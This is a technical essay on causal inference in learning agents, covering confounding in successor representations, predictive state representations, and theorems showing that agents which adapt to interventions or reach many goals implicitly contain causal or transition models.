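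The lamp comes first in both worlds, so time order doesn't distinguish them. Economists use a weaker notion called Granger causality, in which one series "causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other's future. The lamp Granger-causes the buzzer even in the timer world. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) places Granger causality at "seeing", the lowest of Pearl's three levels.

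Suppose the learner can now either press a switch, which lights the lamp, or wait at the start of each trial. It stores a separate row for each action. M(start, press, buzzer) is 0.81 in the trigger world and 0.081 in the timer world, where waiting gives the same value. The learner can now tell the worlds apart without a graph. Its decision rule can also use these values, so if the buzzer brings a reward, the learner will press in the trigger world and be indifferent in the timer world.

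A learner that averages over whole trials will find these correct values, but the temporal-difference rule may not. Suppose the learner presses on half of the trials in the timer world. The lamp then lights on 55% of all trials and the buzzer sounds on 10%, so the stored M(lamp, buzzer) falls to about 0.9 × 0.1/0.55 = 0.16. The rule uses this one number to compute the predictions for both actions. The lamp always lights after pressing and lights one time in ten after waiting, so the learner arrives at about 0.147 for pressing and 0.015 for waiting. These predictions imply that pressing makes the buzzer ten times as likely, although pressing has no effect on it.

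The mistake comes from treating "lamp lit" as one state. The buzzer always sounds after the timer lights the lamp, but usually doesn't after the learner lights it. If the state also records whether the learner pressed, the predictions are 0.9 without a press and 0.09 with one, and both actions correctly get 0.081. So even a learner that experiments can find an effect that doesn't exist if its states leave out relevant information.

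### When an action counts as an intervention

The transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) are supposed to give the effect of doing a in state s. A learner estimates them by counting what followed a, which is a matter of seeing. To find out when the two agree, let u be anything outside the recorded state that also affects what happens next. Then

P(s′|s,a) = Σ P(u|s,a) P(s′|s,a,u)

P(s′|s,do(a)) = Σ P(u|s) P(s′|s,a,u),

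where both sums run over the values of u. The only difference is in the weights. The sums are equal if P(u|s,a) = P(u|s), which means that someone who knows the state learns nothing more about u from the choice of action. *Outcome-Aware Agents* gives the condition in similar terms: the agent conditions on the full state, and nothing unobserved drives both the action and the outcome. A learner that chooses by looking at s, or by tossing a coin, satisfies the condition on u automatically.

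Records of another agent's choices may not show what an action causes. Suppose a caretaker in the timer world can see the timer and presses the switch only on trials when the timer is about to go off. In the caretaker's records, the buzzer follows every press. A learner that builds its action-specific table from these records will store M(start, press, buzzer) = 0.81, the same value as in the trigger world. But when the learner presses the switch itself, nine out of ten presses will be followed by silence. The timer confounds the caretaker's action and the buzzer, and storing separate predictions for each action does not prevent the resulting error.

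A medical version comes from Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, and their headaches also last longer. In the model, severity Z determines the dose T and the duration Y, apart from random noise, through

T = Z^a and Y = Z^b/T^c.

The paper plots an example with a = 1.5, b = 2.68 and c = 1. With the paper's noise levels, these values imply that average duration in the records rises roughly as the dose to the power 0.63, so people who took twice the dose had headaches that lasted about 55% longer on average. Yet giving someone twice the dose halves the expected duration. Among people whose headaches were about equally severe, the records correctly show duration falling as the dose rises, so a learner whose state included severity would not be misled.

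An agent's records of its own actions can also be confounded. This happens if a robot chose its past actions using a camera image and its designer later leaves that image out of the stored state s. The robot's choices then carry information about things that s does not contain, so they confound the data just as the caretaker's choices do.

The opposite mistake is to draw conclusions about hidden causes from one's own actions. An agent that knows the caretaker's habits might press the switch and take its own press as a sign that the timer is about to go off. Adaptive Agents' *Measure-Theoretic Causality* describes ordinary Bayesian probability as a model of passive observers, and says that an agent interacting with the world has to treat its actions as interventions.

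Even when T(s′|s,a) equals the effect of do(a), the action sets the switch, not the lamp. In a shared-wire world, the switch and the timer each send current down one wire that lights the lamp and, a step later, sounds the buzzer. The buzzer has no sensor and doesn't depend on the lamp. Pressing the switch is always followed by a buzz, as in the trigger world, and the learner's table has the same entries in both worlds. To tell them apart, someone has to unscrew the bulb and check whether pressing the switch still sounds the buzzer.

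| Probability of a buzz | Trigger world | Timer world | Shared-wire world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp lights and nobody has touched anything | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The learner presses the switch | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Someone unscrews the bulb and the learner waits | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, list three requirements for an ideal intervention: nothing in the system being studied causes it, it acts directly on its target variable, and it affects anything downstream only through that target. The caretaker's presses violate the first requirement. Presses in the shared-wire world, treated as interventions on the lamp, violate the third. Yiu and colleagues think that deliberate actions meet all three requirements in many everyday circumstances, which is plausible, but a learner can't tell from its own table whether they do. *Right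 for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) contains a similar theorem, which shows that actions implement valid do-operations if they satisfy a condition it calls actuator independence.

It is hard to say in general which actions count as interventions. As Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) put it in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, an action that intervenes on a treatment should presumably change the treatment without changing how the outcome depends on it. But they find that the natural way of making this precise is circular. If pressing the switch counts as an intervention on the lamp only when everything else behaves as the model predicts, then no press can refute the model. Someone who believed in the trigger world and pressed the switch in the timer world could explain away each silence by saying that the press must have disturbed the sensor.

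### Predictive state representations

In the timer world, the learner went wrong because its state left out who had lit the lamp. Predictive state representations get such information from the learner's history. Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002), in *Predictive Representations of State*, build them out of tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "press, lamp, wait, buzzer". Its prediction is the probability of getting those observations in order if the agent takes those actions in order. Given a history h, the prediction for a test t is

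P(t|h) = P(ht)/P(h),

where ht is the history followed by the test. A set of tests is a predictive state representation if their predictions are enough to work out the prediction for any other test. The agent then needs no hidden states. Its description of the present is a short list of probabilities about things it could do and see.

The paper's example is a row of five positions that the agent cannot see. The action "float" moves it one step left or right at random (at the ends, it may stay where it is). The action "reset" takes it to the right-hand end. The agent observes 1 if it resets when already at the right-hand end, and 0 otherwise. Just after a reset, another reset is certain to give a 1. The probability is 0.5 after one or two floats, 0.375 after three or four, and 0.3125 after five or six, and it falls gradually toward 0.2.

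No fixed window of recent observations is enough to predict this exactly, because the last reset may be further back than the window. The conventional solution is to track a probability for each of the five positions, but the predictions for two tests, "reset, 1" and "float, 0, reset, 1", are enough. These predictions are always two neighbouring numbers in the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, and so on. The pair is (0.5, 0.5) after one float and (0.5, 0.375) after two, and each pair determines the next.

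However, calculating the next pair requires a nonlinear rule. Littman and colleagues mostly study the linear version, in which the prediction for any test is a weighted sum of the stored predictions. The linear version needs five tests in this world. They prove that it never needs more tests than the smallest conventional model has hidden states.

The successor representation depends on a policy, whereas these predictions do not. From the right-hand end, with γ = 0.9, an agent that always resets can expect a discounted total of ten 1s, and an agent that always floats can expect none. A table learned under one policy therefore gives the wrong total for the other. The predictions for the two tests stay correct under both policies, and one can compute either total from them. Littman and colleagues describe a test as "a kind of experiment that could be performed", so its prediction is about what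 would happen if the agent took particular actions, whereas M averages over whatever actions the agent happens to take.

With the lamp, the test "press, lamp, wait, buzzer" has a prediction of 1 in the trigger world and 0.1 in the timer world. Conditioning on the history also prevents the confusion that misled the temporal-difference learner. In the timer world, the prediction for "wait, buzzer" is 0.1/0.1 = 1 after "wait, lamp" and 0.1/1 = 0.1 after "press, lamp". The agent predicts correctly in both cases without explicitly representing the timer.

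Littman and colleagues left open the question of how an agent would learn these predictions. They noted that learning gets harder once the agent chooses among actions, because the outcomes in the data then depend on its behaviour. Suppose an agent waits a second time only if the lamp has lit. Every record of two waits in a row will then include a lamp and a buzzer, so simple counting gives "wait, lamp, wait, buzzer" a probability of 1, when the correct figure is 0.1. Estimating the probability of each step separately and multiplying the results would avoid this error, but it would not remove the confounding in the caretaker's records.

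The tests also cover only the agent's own actions. The trigger world and the shared-wire world give identical predictions for every sequence of presses and waits, so no predictive state representation built on those two actions can distinguish them. A correct causal network that includes the lamp as a variable can predict what happens when someone unscrews the bulb, because one can delete the network's rule for the lamp. To predict this with a predictive state representation, the agent would need "unscrew" in its list of actions and some experience of using it.

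### A causal graph from a successor representation

Aitsahalia, Gungi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Deterministic Causal Graphs Using Reinforcement Learning in Cognitive Tasks*, propose building a causal graph directly from a successor representation. The representation is a table that counts visits from the next step onwards, learned with a temporal-difference rule. If the entry for s and s′ is above a threshold τ, the graph gets an arrow from s to s′. The agent chooses its actions by consulting the graph, not the table. The motivation is partly computational, since full Bayesian inference over causal structures requires too much computation to be a plausible account of what brains do. It is also partly evolutionary, since in the model any state outside the graph might lead to death, which makes finding a reliable structure very valuable in itself.

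The threshold does explain some behaviour. In a standard laboratory task, a first choice usually leads to one of two second-stage states and occasionally to the other. The threshold deletes the occasional transitions, and Aitsahalia and colleagues can adjust it to produce choices that look more model-based or more model-free. They report that the model also accounts for findings on conditioning and on why animals seek information that brings them no reward.

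As a method for finding causes, though, it has the same limits as the table. For a learner that only watches the lamp, the entry for lamp and buzzer is 1 in both the trigger world and the timer world. Any threshold below 1 produces the arrow in both, and because the tables are identical, no other transformation of them could tell the two worlds apart.

How much acting would help depends on how often the learner acts. If it presses the switch on half of the trials in the timer world, the entry falls to 0.18 and a threshold of 0.5 correctly removes the arrow. If it presses on one trial in a hundred, the entry is still 0.92 and the arrow stays. Yet the learner could eventually learn from those few presses alone that the lamp does nothing.

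The table also doesn't distinguish direct from indirect links. In a chain where A always leads to B and B always leads to C, the entry for A and C is 0.9 when γ is 0.9. A direct link that works seven times in ten may have an entry of only 0.7. Any threshold low enough to keep the unreliable link will also add an arrow straight from A to C, so the graph is better described as showing what reliably follows what. When Aitsahalia and colleagues published the proposal, they were still piloting a task in which people learn from direct interventions. That task would be a more relevant test of whether the graph is causal.

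### Does a learner need a causal model to reason about causes?

Pearl argues that causal questions require "snapping out of statistical vocabulary", a remark Mlodozeniec and colleagues quote, and that the do-operator supplies what this vocabulary lacks. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, draws on Pearl to argue that large language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. *Forget BIT* likewise concludes that a model trained only on passively collected text can imitate causal reasoning without carrying it out. One weakness in this kind of argument is that text isn't purely passive data, because it contains many reports of what happened when people did things, such as pressing a switch and hearing nothing.

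Mlodozeniec and colleagues disagree, and answer the aspirin question with ordinary probability. They write down a single joint distribution over the world in which people chose their own doses and a hypothetical world in which someone assigns them. The hypothetical world keeps every rule of the first except the one for the dose, as in the truncated factorisation formula. They can then use records from the first world to make predictions about the second without the do-operator. They accept Pearl's tools as convenient shorthand, and think the dispute is largely about the word "statistical", which one side uses only for associations among observed variables.

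This seems right as a point about language. In the lamp example, we can add a variable for whether a hand pressed the switch, and the effect of pressing becomes the ordinary conditional probability of a buzz given a press. This also supports the case for predictive representations, since a successor representation over these richer states contains that probability.

But the assumptions that connect the two aspirin worlds are causal in any notation, and they don't come from the records. Pearl's central point therefore still holds, in a different form. A passive learner lacks either data or assumptions. For example, adding a variable for the hand doesn't help a learner that has never seen a hand on the switch.

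The Bayesian approach gives a graded answer where Pearl's calculus would show only that the data don't determine one. Gradient Institute's *Causal Inference with Bayes Rule* describes this as softening the boundary between tractable and impossible queries. Suppose a learner starts out considering the trigger world and the timer world equally likely. However long it watches, the odds stay even, and its probability of a buzz after a press stays at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If it then presses once, silence rules out the trigger world, while a buzz raises that world's probability to 0.5/0.55, or 91%.

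*World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025) does not sharply distinguish P(y|x) from P(y|do(x)). It treats an intervention as an unusual input to a learned model, and if the prediction is wrong, it recommends adding a few examples of the right kind of intervention to the training data. This would work for the lamp, provided someone notices the error and can press the switch.

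Philosophers and psychologists who define causes by what interventions do are more willing to credit learners that act with causal learning. Yiu and colleagues, who include the psychologist Alison Gopnik, cite the philosopher James Woodward for the idea that reinforcement learning is a narrow form of causal learning. It is causal because it connects an agent's own interventions to their outcomes, which purely associative learning, such as classical conditioning, does not do. It is narrow because it usually covers only the agent's own actions and the rewards that follow them. It also has a different aim, since a reinforcement learner explores to collect more reward later, whereas a causal learner tries to form an accurate picture of the world.

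*Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain* (Gopnik, 2024) proposes empowerment as a way to bring the two together. Empowerment is an internal reward for making outcomes depend on actions, measured by the mutual information between them. If a learner presses the switch on half of its trials, the mutual information between pressing and buzzing is about 0.76 bits in the trigger world and zero in the timer world. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore tend to press the switch in the trigger world even if the buzzer brings it no other reward. Gopnik argues that gaining empowerment and learning an accurate causal model necessarily go together, though the model may be only implicit.

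The shared-wire world casts some doubt on that claim. The mutual information between pressing and buzzing is 0.76 bits there too, so an agent that controls only the switch gains just as much empowerment whether or not the lamp plays any part. Empowerment could favour the correct model only if the agent also gained control over the bulb. Yiu and colleagues allow for this kind of limit, suggesting that causal understanding, in evolution and childhood, begins with the effects of one's own actions, extends to the effects of other people's, and only then becomes impersonal. A child who had only ever pressed the switch could learn what the lamp does by watching someone else unscrew the bulb. A learner whose table has rows only for its own actions cannot record that observation.

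## Proof that adapting to interventions requires a causal model

We can also look for causal knowledge in an agent's behaviour. An agent that keeps making good decisions after someone changes how its environment works may need a causal model, or a cruder kind of generalisation may be enough. Richens and Everitt proved that, for one class of decisions, an agent that adapts to enough different changes must have learned a causal model. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or how anyone trained it.

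### Causal influence diagrams and local interventions

Richens and Everitt describe a task with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal Bayesian network with a decision and a utility added. The agent chooses a rule for making the decision based on the variables it can observe, and tries to maximize expected utility. The other variables make up the environment.

In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to give patients a painkiller. Two diseases, X and Y, affect how much the drug helps, but the doctor cannot observe either, and so needs a single policy for the whole population. Suppose giving the drug has the following net benefit (the numbers here are made up), while withholding it has a benefit of 0:

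| | Without Y | With Y |
|---|---|---|
| Without X | −2 | 3 |
| With X | 4 | 8 |

Suppose also that 40% of people have X, and that X makes Y more likely. Half of the people with X have Y, compared with 20% of everyone else.

A local intervention changes a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. It can set the variable to a constant (for instance, by curing everyone of X), add a fixed amount to it, or swap "yes" and "no". Richens and Everitt chose this class because such interventions make sense for any causal graph, whereas one that made Y depend on X would create a loop if Y already caused X. They also allow mixtures, which apply one local intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

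The agent learns which intervention has occurred and chooses a policy. Its regret is the expected utility of the best policy for the changed environment minus that of the policy it chose.

The theorems need two main conditions. First, the decision must not affect the utility by changing the environment. The painkiller satisfies this because it relieves pain without curing either disease. Second, there must be no single policy that is best in every possible environment, since an agent with such a policy could act optimally without knowing anything about the environment.

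By Theorem 1, for almost all such tasks, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility.

### Finding the point where the decision flips

The paper's appendix works through the case of two hidden yes-or-no variables, which matches the doctor example. An analyst knows the table of benefits and can ask what the doctor would do in any hypothetical population, but has no data on patients.

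The analyst first asks about a population where everyone has been cured of X. Since 20% of these people would have Y, the drug would be worth 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 = −1 on average, so the doctor would withhold it. The analyst learns from this answer only that the average is negative.

To find its size, the analyst mixes this population with one where the table already gives the drug's value. If everyone has X and nobody has Y, for example, the drug is worth 4. When a share q of the mixture comes from the cured population, the average value is −q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 5q. The doctor therefore gives the drug when q is below 0.8 and withholds it when q is above 0.8. By asking about many values of q, the analyst can locate this flip and solve for the unknown average Δ:

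0.8Δ + 0.2 × 4 = 0, so Δ = −1.

If p is the probability of Y in the cured population, then −2(1 − p) + 3p = −1, which gives p = 0.2.

The analyst then repeats the procedure for a population where everyone has X, mixing it with one where nobody has either disease. The doctor's decision flips at q = 0.25, which implies that 50% of people have Y when everyone has X. Intervening on X therefore changes the probability of Y, so X causes Y. When the analyst intervenes on Y instead, the decision flips at q = 5/6 if nobody has Y and at q = 2/7 if everyone does. Both imply that 40% of people have X, so Y does not cause X. The analyst has now recovered the whole network from the four flip points.

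The general proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes. At each step, the analyst fixes every variable that is not on the path from the variable of interest to the utility. The flip point then depends on only one unknown probability, because the analyst has already found the others in earlier steps.

The proof also covers variables that matter only because the agent observes them. A barometer reading does not affect a sailor's safety directly, but it affects the decision to sail, so it counts as upstream of the utility. To recover its causes, the analyst hides the agent's other observations. If a sailor responded optimally to every jammed or reversed barometer, and to every change in the air pressure and the storms, the analyst could infer from the sailor's choices that pressure drives both the reading and the storm.

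The decision's responses to interventions are enough to answer every question about interventions on the upstream variables. This is somewhat surprising, because the decision is the only variable whose responses the analyst sees.

### Agents that make mistakes

In Theorem 2, the agent can have a regret of up to δ in each changed environment. The doctor's decision can then flip at any q where the two choices differ in value by at most δ. For small δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

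Suppose the analyst again sees flips at 0.8 and 0.25, but knows only that the doctor's regret is at most 0.1. The probability of Y is then between 0.175 and 0.225 when nobody has X, and between 0.4 and 0.6 when everyone does. These ranges do not overlap, so the analyst can still conclude that X causes Y. If the regret can be as high as 0.4, the ranges widen to 0.1–0.3 and 0.1–0.9. They now overlap, so the procedure leaves out the arrow from X to Y. In general, the procedure can miss weak causal links but does not add false ones.

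Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They measured regret relative to the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any intervention. With a regret bound of 30%, the procedure found the right direction of causation in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors in the graph and the probabilities increased with regret, but apparently less than proportionally.

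However, the agents in this experiment were simulated by a program that computed the optimal policy and chose at random whenever both decisions satisfied the regret bound. The results show that the extraction procedure tolerates errors in a very small network, but they are not evidence that any trained system adapts well enough for the theorem to apply.

Theorem 3 proves the converse, that anyone who has the causal network can compute the best policy after any intervention. Small errors in the network's probabilities cause regret that grows in proportion to the errors. This holds for any utility that depends on the network's variables, so the same network would also work for a doctor with different goals.

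### How far the theorems reach

The phrase "almost all" excludes finely tuned tasks. In the paper's example, a variable X controls how widely Y varies but not its average, and the utility is the decision plus Y. Changing X never changes which decision is best, so the policies contain no information about X. Such exact coincidences have probability zero, like the exceptions to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Near-coincidences are more common, and if the agent has even a small regret, its policies may not reveal a variable that hardly affects the best decision. The policies also contain no information about variables that are not upstream of the utility.

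The premise is demanding because the agent must adapt to interventions on every upstream variable, including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that adapt to fewer interventions still have some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

Telling the agent which intervention has occurred is also artificial. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, a forum post, compares this to giving the agent a sense organ that lies outside the world. A commenter who appears to be one of the paper's authors replies that adapting without being told is strictly harder. An agent that can do so could ignore the extra information if it were given, so the theorem would still apply.

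This reply is correct, but an uninformed agent could rarely satisfy the premise. If two interventions produce the same observations but require different decisions, the agent must do badly after at least one of them. The doctor, who observes nothing about the diseases, could not adapt at all without being told about the intervention. A planner can handle this uncertainty by assigning probabilities to the possible interventions as well as to the states, as in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026). But that method starts from a causal model, so it can't test whether an agent has learned one.

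If the doctor found the best policy for each population by trial and error, the analyst could still recover the network from the results, but some of the causal information would have come from the new populations. To show that the doctor knew it beforehand, the analyst has to ask for decisions before the doctor practises on those populations. Richens and Everitt therefore emphasise cases such as a doctor who moves to a new ward, where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, and must decide well without experimenting on them.

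A learner can adapt without practice only if its training data contained enough information to identify the causal graph. For example, if a learner has only watched the lamp and the buzzer, no training method could prepare it to bet correctly on what happens after someone switches on the lamp in both the trigger world and the timer world.

### Extensions to sequential tasks

The condition that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most of reinforcement learning. A rat that chooses the left door changes its next location, which affects its reward. In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, Ceriscioli (2026) describes the original result as covering "a very limited set of decision tasks".

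Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed the condition that an agent's actions do not affect its surroundings. Their proof uses the same flip points. An earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives a causal discovery algorithm and uses a lawn sprinkler as an example. A controller knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. It gains utility when the grass is wet but loses utility whenever it uses the sprinkler. Switching the sprinkler on wets the grass, so the decision affects utility through the environment.

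The workshop algorithm requires more prior knowledge than the original procedure, because the analyst must already know which variables the decision directly affects and with what probabilities. In the sprinkler example, the analyst must know how the sprinkler and the rain together affect the grass. The algorithm discovers only how the other variables affect each other, such as how the month affects rain. It also requires an optimal agent, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

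For a task with many time steps, Ceriscioli and Mohan analyse two consecutive steps, assuming that the same causal rules hold throughout. The analyst then needs to know the decision's effects only within the current step, and can recover its effects on the next step. The analyst can compute the transition model from the resulting network.

However, the construction uses decisions that are optimal for the reward in the current step. Most reinforcement learners would give up some immediate reward for more later, so their ordinary choices are not quite the data that the algorithm needs. (Other theorems recover a transition model from agents that can reach many different goals.)

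### Recovering a model without finding one inside the agent

Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", in the sense of having learned a causal model. The forum post objects that this makes the result sound like a claim about the agent's internal structure. It compares the theorem to von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising a utility function. That result does not show that people consult a utility function in their heads.

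The objection is fair, since the doctor might work from a long list of thresholds, such as 0.8 and 0.25, without considering whether X causes Y. The list would contain the same information as the network, but in a form that is useful for this decision and hard to use for most others.

One could test for a more usable model by changing the utility. By Theorem 3, a doctor who has the network and can compute with it needs no new data to decide well about, say, a drug that helps only people with Y. A doctor with only the list of thresholds would first have to solve the analyst's equations. Richens and Everitt speculate that causal models learned from one objective could help explain why some systems handle tasks they never trained on.

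The post also points out that the recovered model depends on which variables the analyst chooses. The analyst could ask the same person about salt intake and blood pressure, or about diet and life expectancy, and get two different graphs. Each would describe the person's implied beliefs about the chosen variables, but might not match how the person mentally divides up the subject.

### Does a successor-representation learner meet the premise?

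Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the utility stays fixed while the environment changes. The strength of the successor representation is adapting to new rewards, so the theorem does not apply to an agent just because it performs well after a change of reward. Richens and Everitt do not discuss the successor representation, but its definition implies that a learner relying on it alone does not meet their premise.

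The learner receives no input indicating that the environment has changed. With the crossed routes in the two-chain world, its regret is 8.1 − 0.81 = 7.29, the entire difference between the two starts. Even the extended theorem for sequential tasks therefore implies nothing about this learner. If it practises in the changed world, it will eventually choose correctly, but only after practice has supplied the information it lacked about the change.

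The causal information may still be present despite this failure, since the transition model may be recoverable from the learner's table. By Theorem 3, a learner with high regret either lacks a sufficiently accurate causal model or does not use it properly, and we cannot tell which from regret alone.

The agent that Bobrin and colleagues trained to infer its current maze layout comes closer to meeting the proof's premise, because it adjusts its predictions to the dynamics. To meet the premise, it would need low regret under interventions on every relevant part of the maze, which is a much stronger result than higher average returns on a sample of layouts.

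### Inferring causal beliefs from preferences

Some theorems don't require the agent to do well, and recover its beliefs whether or not they are true. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) starts from a person's preferences between interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the interest rate is 5%, borrow a million dollars". If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as if maximising expected utility in some causal model. The theorem gives the model's equations, the person's probabilities for outside factors and a utility for each outcome. Halpern and Piermont also work out when the preferences fit only one causal model.

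The key step is to infer causal beliefs from indifference between interventions. Suppose a woman cares whether a buzzer sounds, and while it is silent she must choose between switching on a lamp and both switching on the lamp and sounding the buzzer. Indifference between these interventions suggests she thinks switching on the lamp would sound the buzzer anyway. If she strictly prefers one, she thinks the lamp alone might leave the buzzer silent.

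Schenone's *Causality* (2018) had already given axioms under which preferences determine a unique causal graph. Halpern and Piermont argue that their approach reveals more about the mechanisms because it recovers equations, whereas Schenone defines causation through statistical dependence.

Both results could apply to an agent that is badly wrong about the world. Someone in the timer world could have consistent preferences and still believe that the lamp sets off the buzzer. Richens and Everitt can recover the true network only because low regret forces the agent's implied beliefs to match it. Their theorem does not show that the agent contains a causal model, and neither do consistent preferences. An observer would also need to know the agent's preferences over a very large set of interventions, many of which nobody could carry out.

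### Predicting an agent from one environment

In practice, an observer has usually seen an agent in only one or a few environments and wants to predict what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much the observer can conclude. The paper assumes that some causal model describes the agent's choices, that the agent picks the decision this model rates highest, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment.

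The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood-pressure condition. Treatment 1 succeeds in 60% of all patients and treatment 0 in 40%. The hospital then wants to use the system on patients taking a second drug, which gives all of them the condition.

Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree exactly on the training data. In the first model, treatment 1 would succeed in 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 in 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would succeed in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. The models differ in how hidden traits affect patients whose blood pressure the drug has changed, and the training data contain no such patients. Two AIs, one with each model, would behave identically in training but choose opposite treatments for the new patients.

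The data still limit what the AI can believe. Across all models that fit the data, its estimate of treatment 1's advantage lies between −0.4 and 0.8, compared with −1 to 1 without data. The observer can rule out a treatment only if this range excludes zero, which is more likely when the value set by the intervention was already common in training. Observing the AI in environments with interventions on some of the relevant variables can also narrow the range. But if the AI knows only that some mechanism has changed, and not how, the range is again −1 to 1, whatever the observer has seen.

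The same method bounds the AI's beliefs about counterfactuals. Behaviour in one environment can never show that an AI considers its decision fair, meaning that the patient would have fared equally well as a member of another group. The possible values for the difference in outcome between groups always include zero and span a range of 1. The AI's beliefs about harm are easier to bound. If a treatment and its alternative each succeed in 90% of patients, an AI that predicts this correctly must believe that at most 10% of patients would fail with the treatment but succeed with the alternative.

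## Proofs that reaching many goals requires a transition model

Richens and Everitt's theorem is about agents that adapt to changed environments. Other theorems keep the environment fixed and vary the goal, which is closer to what predictive representations are good at. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can reach enough different goals, an observer can compute an approximate transition model from the agent's policy.

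### Goals as sequences of steps

In this theorem the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. The agent is "goal-conditioned", meaning that it receives a goal instead of rewards and chooses its actions based on that goal and on what has happened so far.

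A simple goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal puts simple goals in order and can include alternative sequences. Its depth n is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot succeeds if it repairs a machine or alerts an engineer. Repairing the machine takes a long sequence of actions, each of which must have the right result. Alerting the engineer requires the robot to eventually find the engineer and raise the alarm.

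The agent can be imperfect. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. For example, if the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must reach it at least 60% of the time.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose the robot often has to push a door that sticks, and the door opens on 70% of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this number can find it by giving the robot goals of the following kind. The robot must push the door ten times, coming back to it after each push. It must also do one of two things:

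- raise its left arm at the start, and then have the door open at most k times
- raise its right arm at the start, and then have the door open more than k times.

When k is 6, the first option has a 35% chance of success and the second 65%, so a perfect robot raises its right arm. When k is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it raises its left arm. Because the robot switches arms at 7, the median number of openings is 7. Richens and colleagues subtract a half and divide by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. The observer only needs to know which arm the robot would raise for each k, so the robot never has to touch the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state produces the whole transition model.

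The rest of the building doesn't affect the choice, because the robot has no time limit and can reach every state, so it can always get back to the door. Its chance of success depends only on how often the door opens.

A robot with a failure rate of δ can choose the worse option only if that option's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the better one's. With δ = 0.2, the robot must still switch at 7, because the worse option's chance is never more than 62% of the better one's. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anything from 0.55 to 0.75.

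### How accurate the recovered model is

A goal with N attempts has a depth of 2N + 1: one step for the initial signal and two for each attempt. If P is the true transition probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem states that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. Goals of this depth involve 50 attempts. The bound is loose for a perfect agent, which would switch at 25 successes and give an estimate of 0.49, an error of 0.01. When δ is small and n is large, the error is of order δ/√n + 1/n.

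Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.99 might succeed only a hundredth as often as the best possible agent, but if this failure rate holds up to a depth of 10,001, the bound is again 0.07. (Whether any imperfect agent could keep its failure rate constant at such depths is another matter.)

The bound limits the absolute error, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions without knowing that a rare transition ever happens. If the transition's probability P is 0.001, the error at depth 101 can be 0.0045, more than four times P.

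The proof needs the agent to do well on only a small set of goals for each transition, but these goals are unusual. Stating "at most 25 times out of 50" in the paper's formal language requires listing every acceptable order of successes and failures, and the two alternatives together cover all 2⁵⁰ orders. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that much simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between r successes in a row and s failures in a row.

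Suppose another door opens on 30% of pushes. A perfect robot would rather aim for three failures in a row (34%) than one success (30%), but would choose one success over four failures in a row (24%). From these two choices, an observer can calculate that P, the door's chance of opening, is between 0.276 and 0.318. With runs of up to N attempts, the error shrinks in proportion to (log N)/N, faster than in the original bound. The proof covers agents that don't choose at random and have a failure rate below one half.

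### An experiment with planning agents

Richens and colleagues tried a similar procedure, also based on runs of successes and failures, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the recovered models, but they were still fairly accurate. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in a transition probability was 0.066 when the goals had a maximum depth of 10, and 0.031 when the maximum was 600. For agents with only 500 steps, the error fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because the agents' own knowledge was poor. The results suggest that low average failure can be enough to recover a fairly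 accurate model in practice, even if the agent fails completely on some goals.

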